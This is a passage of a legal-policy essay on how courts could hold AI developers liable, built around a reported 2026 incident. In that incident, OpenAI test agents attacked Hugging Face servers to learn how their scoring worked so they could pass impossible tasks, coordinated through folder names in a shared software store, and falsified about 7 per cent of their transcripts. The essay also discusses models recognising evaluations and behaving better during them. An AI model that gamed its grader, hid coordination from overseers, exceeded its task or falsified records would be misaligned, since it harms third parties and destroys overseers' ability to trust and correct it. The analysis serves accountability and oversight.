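To assess whether less intrusive means were available, a judge could compare the test with a better isolated version. The agents all installed software from one shared store, which did not keep users apart. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it is setting up more isolated test environments and further restricting internet access. That suggests a safer test was possible. But California's rules of evidence generally stop a plaintiff from using later precautions to prove earlier negligence, so the state will need experts to show what OpenAI could have done in July. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block hacking. METR thought the filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but leaving them on would have defeated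 much of the purpose of the test.

A judge could consider all this without an explanation of how the models work inside. Opacity even helps the state in this case. Bonta says OpenAI knew that its models "do not behave predictably", and a company can know that an unpredictable model needs safeguards without foreseeing exactly what it will do. OpenAI's position is stronger in a Florida case about a mass shooting, where a human criminal came between the model and the victims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned.

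OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the lawsuit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The objection has some merit, since The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, but it is a weak legal defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeal court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless, and held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios even though hardly anyone in the business carried them.

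Proving harm may be the state's biggest difficulty. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. Bonta therefore relies heavily on a pattern of incidents. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and according to Xinhua it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. He has to persuade the court that the danger of further attacks already amounts to a public nuisance.

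The fines alone may not hurt. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reported that the state wants 2,500 dollars per violation from each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the total would be 400,000 dollars, about the value of the free computing credits that METR's researchers used to investigate the attack. The total could be far higher if the court counts misleading statements to the public instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about 302 million dollars against Johnson & Johnson on that basis, over its marketing of pelvic mesh. Still, the order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than the money.

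### Other lawsuits against developers

Most earlier claims against OpenAI concern what its chatbot told users. Florida sued in June 2026 on claims including negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states announced suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) pointed out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of these states' claims resemble ones Meta had settled in August.

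Product liability may suit opaque models particularly well. In the *First Amended Complaint* in *Raine v. OpenAI*, Matthew and Maria Raine, whose son Adam died, claim that ChatGPT had a defective design. Under *Barker v. Lull*, a 1978 Californian ruling, a plaintiff can win such a claim by showing that the design caused the injury, unless the manufacturer proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This puts the burden of justifying the design on the party with the information, as in a European rights case. The jury considers how grave and likely the danger was and whether a safer design was feasible. However, developers can dispute whether a chatbot is a product, and the plaintiff must still prove causation, which is difficult when a person has acted on a model's words.

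The most ambitious claim came four days before California's. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that four non-profit groups asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI from developing or deploying any new models. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of injury in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the groups may well be allowed to sue.

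The groups will have more trouble with the remedy. American courts try not to make an injunction more burdensome than needed to protect the plaintiff, which amounts to a less intrusive means test for court orders. If the danger is cyberattacks by agents that escape from tests, an order to secure the test environments is an obvious milder remedy. The groups also warn of a permanent loss of control over AI. A freeze fits that danger better, but they would have to prove that the danger is real, and disagreement among experts would make that difficult, as it would for a European claimant.

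### Regulators, and developers who use the test against them

In the EU, the European Commission is better placed than any private claimant to constrain frontier models. The AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to qualify. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also demand access to a model to evaluate it and require the developer to withdraw it from the market.

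The Act doesn't give the public a right to sue over these duties. Courts get involved mainly when a developer challenges a decision. Judges would then have the Commission's evaluations, which are better initial evidence than most claimants in earlier cases could offer.

However, the July attack shows a gap in the Act, which largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. METR attributed about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack to a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released while the tests were under way. The Commission would have a much clearer case about the agents that ran on Sol than about the others.

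Developers can also use proportionality against the Commission. The Charter protects property and the freedom to conduct a business, so a company that has to withdraw a model can argue that withdrawal will not reduce the risk, or that an extra safeguard would reduce it just as well. The Commission would have to answer with evidence about that model. A developer challenging a limit on training computation could argue instead that the limit catches some harmless large models and misses some dangerous small ones.

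These arguments often fail against legislation, because the CJEU overturns the EU legislature's choice of measure only if it is manifestly inappropriate. In *Pfizer* (2002), an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed although scientists had not proved that this use led to resistant infections in people. The judges required a scientific assessment and would not have accepted a purely hypothetical risk. A regulator with records of real incidents could probably meet that standard for rules on how developers contain their agents. A ban based only on forecasts would be harder to defend.

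### One model, too many aims

To decide whether a measure is suitable, a court must first identify its aim, but a frontier model as a whole has no single aim. The same model may help a chemist plan an experiment, a pupil write an essay and a thief write a fraudulent email, and there is no common standard for judging whether it does all of these well enough to justify its risks. If judges added up all the benefits, as the courts did with the cameras in *Bridges*, almost no individual harm could outweigh them.

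Claimants should therefore challenge something smaller that has an aim, such as a welfare office's use of a model or a hacking test. A court can also compare a model with and without one safeguard. But some of the gravest worries, such as how fast companies are developing more capable models, don't fit any of these claims.

Even for a single use, test results are weaker evidence about a frontier model than they were about police cameras. A face recognition program processes a volunteer's face just as it processes a pedestrian's, but a frontier model can sometimes recognise from the task that it is being tested and may then behave better than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which accompanied the company's November models, reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra. In its September card, OpenAI had already acknowledged "limitations introduced by evaluation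 awareness" in its alignment tests.

Courts have seen a similar problem with cars. Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and cut emissions during them. Researchers exposed this by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can come to recognise tests without being programmed to, but a court should likewise prefer records of how the model behaved in real use. A welfare office could provide them by comparing the model's suggestions on its caseload with what investigators later found.

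A model may behave well in a test only because it recognised the test, so test recognition casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. Misbehaviour by a model that knows it is being tested is strong evidence against it. The agents in July knew they were being scored, and wrote about the scoring at length while they attacked Hugging Face.

In principle, an expert could get around the problem by examining the model's internal activity. Researchers have made progress with tools that translate this activity into text, and Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on them. But Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), wrote that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. He also reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that the team is turning to work that would benefit safety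 sooner. A judge might accept the output of these tools as support for other evidence, but shouldn't decide a case on it alone.

### What outsiders could reconstruct

METR's investigation shows how much people can find out without a complete account of the model. In late July OpenAI agreed to let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, visit its offices to study the attack. They spent six days there over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and they had to request data instead of searching the company's systems themselves.

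They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had used the shared software store as a message board by creating folders whose names were messages. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. According to METR, the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that those with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them. Hugging Face had concluded that the intruders wanted the answers to the test. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their task.

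A court would find this useful because it establishes who did what, in what order and apparently why. To test whether OpenAI had handed over enough, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. A court-appointed expert could use the same method to check whether an authority's disclosure is complete.

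The evidence had flaws that a lawyer for either side would exploit. Agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, so that a transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot, but it could have missed better forgeries. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had AI agents read most of them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had lied in their analysis.

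OpenAI also set the dates that the researchers could examine and could remove anything non-public from their report, although METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions apart from the removals noted in it. The agreed questions did not include whether the safeguards were effective or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, both of which are central to California's case.

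Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. If that's right, three invited researchers saw far more than the state's attorney general could get by subpoena. A judge can enforce a subpoena, order the company to preserve the deactivated model, and let an expert run it. The investigation was possible only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts, so it would also make sense for a court to order developers to keep such records in future tests.

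### Can courts keep up?

Edward Bridges waited two years and eight months between the first scan he complained of and his victory on appeal. OQ waited more than five years between her complaint about Schufa and the CJEU's ruling, and *Urgenda* took six. AI companies work much faster, as the months around the Hugging Face attack show:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July | OpenAI publishes OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) |
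| 11 July | Agents gain control of Hugging Face servers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 3 September | Date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) |
| 30 September | California serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues |
| 17 November | OpenAI publishes the system card for GPT-6.2 |

The three system cards came out about nine weeks apart on average. At that rate, OpenAI would publish nearly thirty of them in the time OQ's case took. By the time a court ruled on whether one model was safe, the ruling would be obsolete. A ruling on how a company must isolate its tests would still apply to each new model, which is another reason to sue over a practice instead of a model.

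Courts can also act before a trial. In May 2020 California sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft under the same Unfair Competition Law and in the same San Francisco court. By August a judge had ordered them to stop treating drivers as independent contractors. The companies never had to comply. They got the order suspended while they appealed, and although the appeal court upheld it in October, voters approved a measure in November that exempted them. The companies had paid to promote that measure. An interim order against OpenAI could come just as quickly and meet similar resistance. The company could also argue that the urgency has passed, since it has shut down the research model and tightened its safeguards.

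The prospect of losing a case can change a company's behaviour sooner than a judgment does. In September 2025, shortly after the Raines sued and before any court had ruled, Bonta told reporters that he was "encouraged" by steps OpenAI had taken in response, according to Bloomberg Law's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Less than fourteen months later, he sued the company over a different danger. Companies have good reason to fix a problem they are already being sued over, but the next serious problem may be one that no plaintiff has thought of.

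Expected liability can also make companies more secretive. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, including the figure of more than 80 incidents, which gives other developers a reason to disclose less. METR's researchers admitted that, while drafting and editing their report, they had kept in mind that it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, though they stood by their conclusions. A legal duty to report incidents, such as the one in the AI Act, reduces this problem because a company that stays silent breaks the law. It is doubtful that the duty applied to the research model behind most of the July attack.
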